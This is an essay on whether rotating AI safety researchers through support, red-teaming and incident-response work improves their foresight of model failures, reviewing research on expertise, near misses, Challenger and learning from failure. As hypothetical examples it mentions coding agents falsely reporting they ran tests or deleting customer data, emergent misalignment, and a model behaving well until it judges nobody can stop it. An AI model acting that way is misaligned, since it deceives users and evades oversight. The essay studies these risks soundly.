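Customer work offers many regular cues. A support engineer might learn that customers who upload scanned contracts soon complain about invented clauses. Feedback on a suggested fix often arrives within hours, but it is weak evidence about causes. A customer who stops writing may have solved the problem, given up, or believed a wrong answer. Support staff who assume that angry customers have misused the product, and ask only about misuse, will also get answers that seem to prove them right. Customer work should therefore make people good at diagnosing familiar complaints but much worse at judging how common a fault is.

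Red teaming has the fastest feedback of the three. A tester types an attack, sees within seconds whether it worked, and can try hundreds of variations in a week. When success is easy to judge, as when the model reveals a planted password, both conditions hold and testers should develop real skill. But to learn whether anyone actually uses the attack, a tester would have to follow the product after release, and a contractor may have moved on by then.

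Incident response gives the clearest view of causes, but only for a few cases, because an investigation takes days or weeks and serious incidents should be rare. Routine alerts are better practice, since a responder may sort dozens in a shift and soon learn which were real. Responders may therefore become very good at spotting failures under way without getting much better at predicting new ones.

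Firefighters can partly make up for a shortage of cases by imagining others. Kahneman and Klein suggest that an experienced commander, through years of thinking and talking about the work, has imagined many more fires than they have fought. Incident responders can study one another's incidents in the same way. Kahneman and Klein also consider the ability to notice that a case fits no familiar pattern a mark of expertise. That may be the most useful skill a safety researcher could learn from incident response, because a new failure mode first appears as a case that doesn't fit.

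None of these jobs gives much practice at predicting how the *next* model will fail. OpenAI's replay study covered four releases in about seven months, so someone who wrote down predictions before each release would have gotten feedback four times. Each release can test many predictions at once, but a change in how the company trains its models could make all of them wrong.

A formula may well estimate how often a failure will occur better than an experienced person can. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Rules do better when cues are weak, largely because they use them consistently. But they need a reliable list of what to measure and fairly stable conditions. A new AI product may offer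 neither, in which case a person's judgement has more to add.

### Knowing the kind of system

Some of the clearest evidence that experience with a specific kind of system helps people find its faults comes from a study of a bank's telephone system. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) recruited 31 computer science students with no training in usability (how easy a product is to use), 19 usability specialists, and 14 specialists who also knew telephone systems. They all read a printed record of one call and looked for breaches of general design principles. In the call, a customer keys in every detail of a $1,000 transfer before learning that the system won't allow it.

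The table gives the share of each group who found a problem, averaged where a row covers several problems.

| | Students | Usability specialists | Specialists who also knew telephone systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 problems | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| The 8 major problems | 29% | 46% | 61% |
| The 8 minor problems | 15% | 36% | 59% |
| Error message comes too late | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Menu gives the number before the option | 3% | 11% | 71% |
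| System reads account numbers in pairs of digits | 6% | 47% | 79% |

The telephone specialists knew that the order of numbers and options, which hardly matters on a screen, matters in a phone menu. When the number comes first, callers have to remember it until they have heard the option and know whether they want it.

The telephone specialists led the other specialists by at least 30 percentage points on five problems, all involving phone use or listening instead of reading. On average, the telephone specialists found 73% of these five problems and the others found 32%. For the other 11 problems, the averages were 54% and 45%. Nielsen concludes that the telephone specialists did better because of their experience with this kind of system, and were not necessarily better at usability in general. That seems right, but the split slightly exaggerates the contrast, because Nielsen chose the five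 problems by the size of the gap and explained them afterwards.

The study's main weakness is its list of problems. Nielsen added six of the 16 after reading the participants' reports, and three of those six are among the five with the largest gaps. If mainly telephone specialists reported a quirk, adding it to the list raised their score, and nobody checked with callers whether it caused any trouble. Nielsen also gives no count of false alarms, and people who report more real faults may report more imaginary ones too. The telephone specialists could have gained their knowledge by designing such systems as easily as by watching people use them, so the study tests familiarity with a type of product more than time in the field.

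Nielsen also estimated what groups would find by combining individual lists at random. Three ordinary usability specialists would together find 74% of the problems, more than the average telephone specialist found alone. Asking three people might therefore replace sending one into the field, but only if someone in the group is able to see the fault. When a fault depends on how people use a particular kind of system, extra people are a poor substitute for one person who knows that kind of system. Five students would have about a 14% chance of including anyone who noticed the menu problem (1 − 0.97⁵), while two telephone specialists would have about a 92% chance.

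Contact with a working system may help in another way. Nielsen pooled 211 problems from six evaluations, three on paper and three with running software. On paper, a single evaluator found 33% of the problems that consisted of something missing, such as advice on how to recover from an error, and about half of all other problems. With running software, a single evaluator found 30% of the problems with something missing and about 25% of the others. Nielsen thinks missing parts were harder to find than other problems only on paper, probably because people who use a system get stuck when they need the missing part, whereas people who read about it can carry on without it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the products differed between the two conditions. It is consistent with Shebl's study, in which hospital teams met away from the wards and left omitted doses off their lists. Researchers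 who work from a description of a planned AI product may overlook missing safeguards for the same reason.

### Finding security flaws

Software security is closer to AI safety, because in both fields people look for faults that an attacker could exploit. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, mostly software professionals, to review a change to a program that manages staff holidays. The researchers had hidden one of two randomly chosen security flaws in the code and did not mention security beforehand.

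Both flaws came from using what a person typed without checking it. One allowed SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types a database command where the program expects ordinary input, such as a staff number. The other let employees buy a negative number of holiday days and receive money for them.

In the first review, 52 of 80 people found the SQL injection flaw, but only 14 of 66 found the holiday flaw, which let an employee buy minus ten days. The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the first flaw and 7 found the second, so 45 of the 66 never found the holiday flaw. Many participants seem to have learned to recognise a well-known attack without learning to look for the mistake behind it. This is what one would expect if expertise consists of recognising familiar cases. It is discouraging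 for anticipating failures, because the ones that most need anticipating have no textbook example yet.

Braz and colleagues also tested about two dozen factors that might explain who found the flaw in the first review. Apart from the type of flaw, two had a detectable effect: how often people had reviewed code in the past year, and how actively they considered vulnerabilities when writing code. Each step up in review frequency, say from weekly to daily, was associated with about 2.6 times the odds of finding the flaw. Years as a professional developer and experience of security incidents made no detectable difference, although participants who found the SQL injection flaw often credited their own experience with such flaws.

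The estimate for incident experience is unfavorable but very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about one-fifth to more than three times the odds, so the study can't rule out a large benefit or a large disadvantage. The category is also broad, since it could include both a person who traced the cause of a break-in and a person whose employer once suffered one.

The finding about review frequency is also uncertain. With two dozen factors tested at a 5% threshold, about one would appear significant by chance. Among the 80 people who missed the flaw at first, those who reviewed code more often were no more likely to find it after the warning. That group may have been too small to show an effect, or frequent reviewers may differ mainly in what they think to look for. The task was also an online exercise with unfamiliar code and nothing at stake.

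Baca, Petersen and colleagues (2009), in *Static Code Analysis to Detect Software Security Vulnerabilities*, found a larger benefit from narrower experience. In an industry experiment, developers had to identify the real security threats among warnings from a tool that scans source code for possible flaws. Only developers with specific experience did better than chance. Experience with such tools more than doubled the number of correct answers, and tool and security experience together almost tripled it. Adding security experience to tool experience therefore raised the number by less than 50%.

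The tool had already pointed to the suspicious code, so this task is more like sorting alerts than predicting a failure. A selection effect is also possible, since people with a talent for the work may be more likely to take up security tools.

### Years on a building site

For *Hazard recognition and risk perception in construction* (2014), Perlman, Sacks and Barak asked 61 people to identify the hazards in a typical building project and to judge how likely and how severe the accidents would be. Some studied photographs and construction documents, and others toured a virtual site projected around them. Superintendents with many years of experience missed some of the hazards. Neither work experience nor hours of safety training appeared to correlate with skill at identifying hazards.

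The study found no correlation, but its sample was small enough that it could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience. Even if the comparison included all 61 people, the true correlation would have had to be about 0.35 or higher for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

People who toured the virtual site correctly identified more hazards than those who worked from photographs and documents. For this task, a realistic view of the site appears to have helped more than years of site work. An AI company might get a similar effect by letting researchers try a customer's set-up before a release, which takes an afternoon rather than six months.

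### Practice, feedback or familiarity?

These findings are easier to reconcile if seeing varied faults and getting feedback on them matters more than years of experience. Developers who use a scanning tool see many different warnings and can find out which ones were real. Frequent code reviewers see many people's mistakes and hear from colleagues about the ones they missed. A site superintendent may walk past the same unguarded edge for years without seeing anyone fall, which provides almost no feedback and may even make the danger seem acceptable.

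But this explanation came after the results, and none of the studies varied the amount of feedback. Nielsen did not record how the telephone specialists had learned what they knew. Safety training on building sites had no apparent benefit, but this is also hard to interpret because training can include a lot of feedback or none.

A simpler explanation is that experience helps when it closely matches the task. This fits the telephone specialists and the tool users at least as well as the explanation based on feedback does. It also fits the code reviewers, whose experience reviewing code helped them review code. It fits the superintendents less well, because their experience closely matched their task but brought no measurable benefit. That result favours the feedback explanation only slightly, because a null result from 61 people is weak evidence.

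Whether familiarity or feedback is what helps researchers affects where a company should send them. Suppose a researcher will later test coding agents. If familiarity is what helps, any job with customers who use coding agents should be useful, including one on a support desk where staff pass hard cases to engineers and never hear back. If feedback is what helps, the researcher may learn more by investigating failures in a different product and finding out what caused each one. A company could test this with little extra work by sending the engineers' findings to half of the researchers on a support desk and comparing the two groups' later predictions. Until someone runs that test, the safest choice is a job that offers both familiarity and feedback.

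Length of service is also a crude measure of what a rotation provides. A superintendent may learn a great deal in the first six months but little between the tenth and twentieth years. People often learn fastest when they are new to a job, as a safety researcher on rotation is. The weak results for years of experience are therefore stronger evidence against treating long service as a qualification than against short placements.

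### What AI researchers have predicted

Few people have measured how well AI researchers predict particular failures. One informal attempt concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Owain Evans, whose team reported the effect, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the team had run a small survey asking people to predict the experiment's outcome, without revealing that it had been surprising. The respondents did not expect the result. Evans also knew of no theory that had predicted it.

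Asking people before they know the answer is the right method, since almost anything can look predictable afterwards. But the survey covers only one result, and Evans describes no comparison between people with and without deployment experience. It shows that a serious failure mode can surprise people who think about AI. That is a reason to want better foresight, but it doesn't show that field work would provide it. Given Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the surprise is to be expected, because nobody had seen similar cases from which to learn the cues.

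The discovery also came from an experiment, not a customer's complaint. A complaint could in principle have led to it. A customer who had retrained a company's model might have reported that their coding assistant had started giving sinister advice, and a researcher on the support desk might have recognized this as something new. But the customer would have had to notice the change and connect it with the training, and the researcher would have had to take an isolated report seriously.

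Broader forecasts about AI are even weaker evidence on whether field experience helps. Kahneman and Klein describe research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experienced political experts made long-term forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They blame the task rather than the experts, arguing that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability may have the same problem. Someone with a good record on them would have shown skill at judging the pace of progress, which is different from foreseeing a failure like calculator hacking.

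A company could collect more relevant evidence without waiting for a full randomised trial. Before its next release, OpenAI could ask its safety researchers which of the 20 behaviours in its replay study will become more common, record how much deployment work each person has done, and score the answers with its existing graders. One researcher's score would be weak evidence at first, because the replay study had only 13 large changes to score, and someone guessing at random would get at least 10 of them right about 5% of the time. Adding more researchers would help less than it seems, because they would all be predicting the same few changes.

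That exercise would leave out failures that are not on the list, which matter more for anticipation. Klein's premortem can quickly collect predictions of those failures. Team members imagine that their project has already ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. The method is based on evidence that people think of more criticisms when they are told that failure is certain. Normally the team members then share their reasons. If the company kept a copy of each person's list from before that discussion, it could check a year later whether the researchers who had worked with customers, red teams or incidents had named more of what went wrong.

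## How field experience can make people miss failures

A premortem collects only the failures that people can imagine, and field experience may lead them to imagine fewer. Someone who spends six months with customers sees mostly ordinary use, where most things go right. Researchers in psychology, sociology and management have described several ways such experience can make people more confident and less alert. Some of their arguments are based on arithmetic and are hard to dispute, but others rely on a single disaster or on statistics that may be faulty.

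### Rare failures

Suppose a researcher on rotation reads 2,000 ordinary conversations, or about 16 per working day for six months. If a failure occurs at random in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰.

| Failure occurs once in | Chance of meeting it in 2,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| 100 conversations | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 18% |
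| 200,000 | 1% |

The researcher would have to read about 139,000 conversations to have an even chance of seeing the rarest of these failures. At the same pace, that would take 35 years. OpenAI's replay method also works poorly for failures rarer than this.

Seeing no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. A researcher who reads 2,000 conversations without seeing a particular failure can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about one in 670 conversations. At that rate, a product with a million conversations a day would have about 1,500 failures daily.

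Personal experience can also mislead in the other direction. If 100 researchers each read 2,000 conversations, about 99 of them would never see the one-in-200,000 failure and might dismiss it. The other would see it once and, from experience alone, estimate its rate at one in 2,000, which is 100 times too high. Only the average of all 100 estimates would be about right.

In *The Myopia of Learning*, a theoretical essay on organisations, Levinthal and March (1993) argue that learning from experience leads people to overlook the distant future, distant places and failures. Skill makes failure rarer, so competent people build up a record of successes that overstates how safe they are. Their example is nuclear safety, where engineers hardly ever experience a major accident, so most of them probably come to overestimate their ability to prevent one. Levinthal and March offer no data on engineers'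 confidence, but the reasoning applies to any job in which success means that nothing happens.

This argument is much weaker for jobs in which people see a concentrated sample of failures. Suppose one conversation in 500 leads to a complaint, and everyone who encounters the one-in-200,000 failure complains. The failure would then account for one complaint in 400, and a researcher who read 2,000 complaints would have more than a 99% chance of seeing it. Incident responders see an even more concentrated sample, so they are more likely to overestimate how common failures are than to overlook them. The argument therefore applies mainly to researchers who watch ordinary use, or who rely on complaints to find failures that users don't notice.

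### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. For example, a coding agent might try to delete a customer's database and fail only because its password had expired. People who work close to deployment will see more near misses than people in a laboratory, so it matters whether they treat these events as warnings.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people often judge near misses as if they were successes. In their first study, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

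Dillon and Tinsley's second set of experiments tested how near misses affect people's later decisions. Everyone received data on the risk of failure, but only the near-miss group also read a paragraph about earlier lucky escapes. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to a drop in the risk people feel, which they distinguish from the statistical risk people can calculate.

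Survival is some evidence that a risk is low, so feeling safer after a near miss isn't always a mistake. People go wrong when they count the near miss as if nothing had failed. Suppose a new agent issues a destructive command in either one session in ten or one in a hundred, and a researcher considers the two rates equally likely. In the first session the researcher watches, the agent issues such a command, but an expired password stops it. If the researcher treats this like any other session without damage, the probability of the higher rate falls slightly, from 50% to 48%, whereas counting the command itself raises that probability to 91%.

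Safety researchers may be better than most people at making this distinction. An article from AIHA, an American association for workplace health professionals, describes safety professionals as nearly the only people who routinely see near misses as warnings. But Dillon and Tinsley's NASA participants were lenient even though their organisation had strong reasons to take near misses seriously. The experiments also used written scenarios with little at stake, so they show a tendency in judgement but not how large the effect would be in someone responsible for a real product.

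Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, also quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate future danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect. A company could easily apply this finding by adding a line to its incident form that asks what would have happened without luck. The form should also ask whether luck or a working safeguard prevented the damage. If a permission check blocked an agent's command, that is reassuring about the check, but it is still worrying that the agent issued the command.

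### Getting used to warning signs

A near miss may reassure people for a while, and a long series of them can change what an organisation considers normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it.

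The engineers had designed the joint so that hot gas would not damage the rings at all, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Vaughan describes a sequence that repeated over the following years. Engineers noticed something the design did not allow for and formally acknowledged a possible danger. They analysed it, found a reason to think the joint would still hold, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew and came back safely. The engineers came to expect the damage they had accepted, so the next anomaly had to be worse to alarm them.

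The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, gave an example of the reasoning. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the erosion were three times as deep, so NASA spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint.

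Vaughan's explanation is disturbing because it does not require anyone to be careless or dishonest. The people who came to treat the damage as normal knew the joint well, followed the review procedures and had data for each decision. Their experience gave them reasons that an outsider would have lacked for accepting each anomaly.

Something similar happened a few months before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, when insulation broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster. There was little follow-up because the mission counted as a success, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). After the same kind of debris destroyed Columbia and killed its crew, investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes (strategy+business,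 *Making the Most of Failure*).

Support work at an AI company could have the same effect. Suppose a coding agent sometimes reports that it has run tests when it hasn't. The first few complaints would alarm a support engineer, but by the fiftieth, the engineer may have a standard reply that tells customers to run the tests themselves. Levinthal and March note that such adjustments can hide a deeper problem, because managers feel less pressure to act when their subordinates deal with each complaint. They make the same point about customers who adapt to a product's faults. A researcher who joins the support desk may learn to give the standard reply too.

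Nobody knows how often this happens. Vaughan studied one organisation, which attracted attention because of a disaster, and there is no comparable record of anomalies that engineers accepted without any harm. Most decisions to accept an anomaly may be sensible. A team that treated every odd reply from a chatbot as an emergency would never release anything, and its false alarms would make warnings easy to ignore.

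The Challenger case also offers evidence for hands-on experience. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, argued against launching in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had inspected the boosters from an earlier cold launch and found soot where gas had leaked past a sealing ring. Direct contact with the hardware helped some people see a danger that the organisation had come to accept, partly because of years of successful flights.

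Vaughan's engineers adjusted their expectations over several years, while a safety researcher on a six-month rotation arrives with few expectations about the product. This is a reason to prefer short placements. The first weeks may be the most valuable, because the newcomer can still tell what is strange. A company could ask each researcher to write down everything surprising in the first two weeks and return to the list at the end of the placement. Items that no longer seem surprising would deserve a second look, because the researcher may have found a good explanation for them or just gotten used to them.

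### Learning from other people's failures

People also have a motive to misread their own failures. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, studied ten years of records covering 6,516 operations by 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts who were learning to do bypass operations without stopping the heart. The researchers counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, which happened about 3% of the time, and adjusted for the patients' age, illnesses and other risks.

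Surgeons did worse after their own failures. Each additional death among a surgeon's patients was associated with about 19% higher odds that a later patient would die, while each success was associated with about 0.7% lower odds. Each death among the patients of a colleague at the same hospital was associated with about 3.5% lower odds, although this result was significant only at the 10% level. Colleagues' successes made no detectable difference.

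KC and colleagues explain this with attribution theory, which concerns how people explain events. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on what those people did. A surgeon who blames a death on the patient's condition has no reason to change anything, but may still study a colleague's mistake closely. The study could not test this explanation because its records contained deaths and dates but not what surgeons thought.

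Past successes seemed to weaken the effect. In one of the study's models, a surgeon's own failures would start to help after roughly 276 successful operations. The surgeons in the study averaged only about 92 operations each, so few would have reached that point. Carnegie Mellon University describes a later study of heart surgeons in which individuals learned from their failures up to a threshold and then stopped. Surgeons with a higher perceived ability to learn reached it later. The two studies differ on the first few failures, but neither supports the idea that more exposure to one's own failures always helps.

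Organisations may learn differently from the people in them. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) examined more than 4,600 orbital launch attempts between 1957 and 2004, of which more than 400 failed. They found that organisations improved after their own failures and those of other organisations, but found no significant improvement from successes. Organisations also learned more from large failures than from small ones. According to strategy+business, they retained 89% of what they had learned from failures after a year, compared with 34% for successes.

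The magazine also states that organisations that had failed went on to fail less often than those that had not. Madsen and Desai make a narrower claim, in a passage reproduced by the blog Winnipeg Agilist (2012). They found that an organisation that fails improves more relative to its own past record. This does not mean that it becomes more reliable than an organisation that succeeded.

### A flaw in the statistics

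Even the narrower claim may be wrong. In both the launch study and the surgeon study, researchers predicted each outcome from the running totals of past successes and past failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that this statistical design can produce evidence of learning when no learning has occurred.

Suppose a launch company's results are pure chance. Its record is a series of strings of successes, each ending in a failure. The failure always comes when the string's total of successes is highest, so successes seem to make failure more likely. A new string of successes then begins, so the failure seems to have helped. Running totals also drift over time in a way that makes the usual significance tests unreliable.

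Bennett and Snyder tested the design on records of 41,704 liver transplants after replacing the real outcomes with random ones. The random data appeared to show learning from failure, and the effect was about twice as large as in the real data. They then used a better method on more than 111,000 transplants, checking whether results improved in the next few operations after a death. They found little sign of learning. If anything, when a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre had a higher risk of also dying within a day.

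The flaw makes failures look helpful and successes look harmful. This is close to what Madsen and Desai found, so their result now looks doubtful. KC and colleagues found the opposite for surgeons' own records, which the flaw can't easily explain. Their significance tests may still be unreliable, and their finding about surgeons' colleagues was already weak. Bennett and Snyder did not rerun either study, and they stress that their results do not rule out learning from failure.

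Bennett and Snyder's work does fit with field research. They quote a study of hospital nurses by Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, who found that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff met every day. The committee that gave Bennett and Snyder's paper an award, quoted in the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, considered such qualitative studies more informative than large datasets analysed with the flawed method.

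The surgeon and launch studies both found a benefit from other people's incidents, which gives modest support to studying them. The trial's third group, who would read incident records instead of rotating, could therefore plausibly do as well as the group in the field. The studies also suggest that whose failures a researcher sees may matter as much as how many. Someone who helped to train a model may be tempted to blame its failures on careless users. A researcher from another team has less reason to do so, so a company might have people investigate failures in systems they did not build.

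People may learn less from failures at other organisations, however. In the surgeon study, failures at other hospitals had no significant effect, perhaps because surgeons hear about deaths at their own hospital in detail and hardly hear about deaths elsewhere. If AI researchers are similar, they will learn less from a short public report about another company's chatbot than from an hour with a colleague who handled an incident. The launch study found learning across organisations, but rocket explosions are hard to keep secret, and that result comes from the doubtful method.

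### Failures that nobody has seen

The most general objection to field experience is that it comes from the past. Levinthal and March argue that what people learn tends to fit earlier conditions better than current ones. They cite Ford, which became so good at making the Model T that switching to the Model A meant closing its factory for a long time. A safety researcher who knows well how people misuse a chatbot may likewise be badly prepared for an agent that can spend money. Worse, the researcher may look for chatbot failures in the agent and feel reassured when they don't appear.

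Levinthal and March also argue that by the time an organisation needs a piece of knowledge, it may be too late to acquire it, but nobody can say beforehand exactly which knowledge will be useful. Broad knowledge takes longer to become useful than knowledge of the current product, but it makes adapting easier. On this view, a company that wants its researchers to anticipate the next system's failures should give them varied placements, even if they learn less about any single product.

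Defenders of field experience can reply that many new failures have smaller precursors. O-rings had been eroding on shuttle flights for years before the Challenger disaster, and shuttles had lost insulation before Columbia did. Precursors also partly answer the objection that some failures are too rare for a researcher to see. If a disastrous failure occurs once in 200,000 conversations but a mild version occurs once in 1,000, a researcher who reads 2,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of seeing the disaster but an 86% chance of seeing the mild version. Seeing it helps only if the researcher treats it as a warning, and near misses and familiarity make that less likely.

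Warning signs are also much easier to find after a failure. Suppose a company records 500 oddities in a year, and five of them turn out to be early signs of serious failures. After each failure, investigators will find the oddity that preceded it and ask why nobody acted. Before the failures, someone picking an oddity at random would have had a 1% chance of choosing one of those five. Field experience would have to improve those odds considerably to be useful, and we can't tell from the shuttle cases whether it does, because investigators started from the disasters and worked backwards.

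The two sides mostly discuss different failures. The argument that early failures foreshadow later ones is strongest when a new system does the same thing as an old one with more power or less supervision. An agent that falsely reports running a test on a hobby project may later make the same false report about a hospital's software. One that deletes the wrong file may delete the wrong database once it has access. People who have seen the minor failure know what it looks like and what tends to trigger it.

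The argument from novelty is strongest when a failure requires an ability or a kind of access that no deployed system has had. For example, if no model has been able to find unknown flaws in widely used software, no customer could have complained about a model exploiting them. The argument also applies to failures that have no mild form. A model that behaved well until it judged that nobody could stop it would leave no warning signs in support tickets. Researchers have to look for these failures through experiments and theory, and more time with customers could make them less worried than they should be.

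Many failures combine a familiar fault with a new ability. Researchers could use field experience to anticipate these failures without assuming that the future will resemble the past. For example, a support engineer could list the quirks that staff have learned to live with. A researcher who knows what the next model will be able to do could then ask what each quirk would lead to in a system that could send payments, change its own permissions or direct a hundred other agents.

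## Whether people who rotate bring their knowledge back

Combining a support engineer's list of quirks with a researcher's knowledge of the next model requires someone who can talk to both. Rotations are meant to produce such people, but nobody seems to have studied whether they do so in AI safety. In other fields, some people who returned from another group had lost influence, while others brought their colleagues large gains.

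In management research, a *boundary spanner* is a person who carries and translates information between groups that work differently. Tushman and Scanlan (1981), in *Boundary Spanning Individuals*, divided this work into two steps: collecting information outside the group and spreading it inside. A boundary spanner therefore needs strong ties on both sides. A researcher who knows everyone in incident response is well informed, but is not a boundary spanner if nobody on the safety team consults them.

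Researchers who spend six months in another team build ties there, but their ties to their home team weaken. As a result, the researchers who learn the most may be the ones their colleagues listen to least when they return.

### Vocabulary, meaning and interests

Carlile (2004), in *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming*, described three barriers to sharing knowledge between groups. It is easy to imagine the same barriers between a safety researcher and an incident responder.

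The simplest obstacle to bringing knowledge back is a difference in vocabulary, which a glossary can fix. For example, a responder may report "a regression", meaning that something that used to work has stopped working, while a researcher may think of the statistical method.

A glossary doesn't help when two people mean different things by the same term without realizing it. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's files. The responder may record the root cause as an overly broad permission setting, correct the setting and close the case. To the researcher, the root cause is whatever made the agent try to delete the files, and nobody has looked for it yet. Carlile's remedy is translation, which requires someone who knows both kinds of work well enough to notice the difference.

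People can understand each other and still have conflicting interests. If managers judge responders by how quickly service returns, a responder will want to wipe the affected machine and restore it from a backup. The researcher wants to keep the machine unchanged because it holds the evidence. Either one of them has to give something up, or they have to agree on a new procedure, such as copying the machine before wiping it.

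Carlile argued that these barriers become harder to cross as a situation becomes more novel, because groups can no longer rely on the terms and understandings they used before. That would make warnings about new kinds of failure especially hard to pass on. A rotation should help with vocabulary and meaning, but it will probably do less about conflicting interests, because a returning researcher has no say in how managers judge responders.

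### When groups listen to someone new

Experiments give some idea of when a group will adopt what a newcomer brings. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Groups via Personnel Rotation*, Kane, Argote and Levine (2005) put 144 students into three-person groups that folded paper sailboats on a small assembly line. Midway through, a member moved from one group to another and brought along the first group's folding method, which was sometimes better than the new group's own and sometimes worse. The experimenters also led some groups to see themselves as parts of one larger group, and others as separate.

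Groups were more likely to adopt a newcomer's method when they shared an identity with the newcomer. The method's quality mattered mainly to these groups, which were more likely to adopt a better method than a worse one. Groups without a shared identity tended to keep their own method even when the newcomer's would have helped them. Sharing an identity seems to have made groups pay enough attention to the newcomer's method to judge whether it was good.

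The experiment was small, with only 12 groups for each combination of identity and quality if the researchers divided the 48 groups evenly. A safety team also can't count the failures it has avoided the way anyone could count the paper boats these groups folded.

Kane (2010), in *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential*, found that a method was more likely to spread between groups that shared an identity than between groups that didn't, but only when its advantages were hard to see. Kane traced the difference to how thoroughly groups considered the method before accepting or rejecting it.

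Researchers on rotation will bring back some knowledge that colleagues can easily check and some that they can't. Colleagues can run a prompt that makes the model delete a file, but they have little to check if the researcher has a sense that hospital clerks trust the model's summaries too much. Shared identity therefore matters most for the knowledge that is hard to check, which is also missing from usage logs.

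Groups can also overlook convincing evidence when only one member has it. Silicon Canals, a news site, describes a June 2026 experiment by Sydney Phlegar and colleagues in which 370 three-person teams chose one of four applicants for a pilot's job. Two members of each team chatted for five minutes beforehand, and the third joined them for the decision. Everyone read notes that made the best applicant look like the worst, but one member of each team also had information showing that this applicant was clearly the best.

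Teams chose correctly 28.7% of the time when one of the original pair had the extra information, but 15% when the newcomer had it. Telling some members that they had scored well on a test of judging people made no detectable difference to the team's decision. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, and typing with strangers for ten minutes is not much like working life.

Leaving the crucial information with one person seems to have hurt the teams' decisions more than that person being new. In a pilot test, individuals who had all the information preferred the right applicant 75% of the time. Individuals and teams aren't strictly comparable, but the drop from 75% to 28.7% is much larger than the drop from 28.7% to 15%. A safety team could avoid some of this problem by having everyone read a returning researcher's case notes before they meet to discuss the next release.

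### Lending a responder instead

The experiments with newcomers resemble a researcher's arrival in the field more than their return from it. They also resemble an arrangement in which a company lends an incident responder to the safety team for a few months.

*When and how groups utilize dissenting newcomer knowledge* (Kane and Rink, 2016) cites a review of 50 years of research, which concluded that groups seldom use what newcomers know. The exceptions include groups that have been performing badly and groups that can plainly see the value of what the newcomer offers. A safety team that has just missed a serious failure may therefore be unusually willing to listen to someone returning from a rotation.

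Kane and Rink also ran two experiments on newcomers who suggested a better way of working. In one, 118 American students imagined belonging to a project group at a medical device company. The newcomer was either permanent or temporary, and talked about what either "we" or "you" should do. Permanent newcomers who said "we" won more acceptance, which made the group more willing to use their knowledge. For temporary newcomers, saying "we" brought no such benefit, and the group's willingness to use their knowledge didn't depend on whether it accepted them.

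An earlier experiment by Rink and Ellemers suggests why. Groups with a permanent newcomer worried about whether the person would fit in, while groups with a temporary newcomer concentrated on the task and used the person's knowledge without treating them as a full member. A team might therefore listen more readily to a visiting responder than to a newly hired one.

A responder on loan already knows how systems fail in use, so the company doesn't have to wait six months for a researcher to learn it, and the research team keeps its researcher. But the responder doesn't know which details matter to research and leaves at the end of the visit, whereas a researcher who returns from the field can still answer questions a year later.

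### Coming home

Returning to a group is different from joining one, because the others remember what the person was like before. In *What Do Groups Learn from Their Worldliest Members?*, Gruenfeld, Martorana and Fan (2000) sent some members of work groups to visit another group. After the members returned, the groups wrote essays about group work, and the researchers tracked whose ideas went into them.

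The travellers came back with more unique ideas than their colleagues, but the groups were less likely to use them. Colleagues saw the travellers as highly involved but more argumentative, and rated their contributions to the essay as less valuable. The travellers had less direct influence after the visit than before it. If the same happens to safety researchers, a rotation could reduce the influence of the people who have the most new ideas.

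However, everyone else also produced more unique ideas after the travellers returned. Arguing with someone who has seen another group may help people think of things they would otherwise have missed, even if they reject what that person says. The groups also had more practice by then, which could explain some of the increase. Even so, a team would judge a rotation better by whether its whole list of possible failures improves than by only counting how many of the returning researcher's suggestions it accepts.

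American professional basketball provides a less artificial example. Thorsten Grohsjean, Gina Dokko and Philip Yang used more than two decades of NBA games to study players who left a team and later rejoined it. According to a summary from Bocconi University, where Grohsjean works, returning players made more assists (passes that lead directly to a score) than newcomers did. But their teammates, especially those who had played with them before, were less likely to assist them than to assist newcomers.

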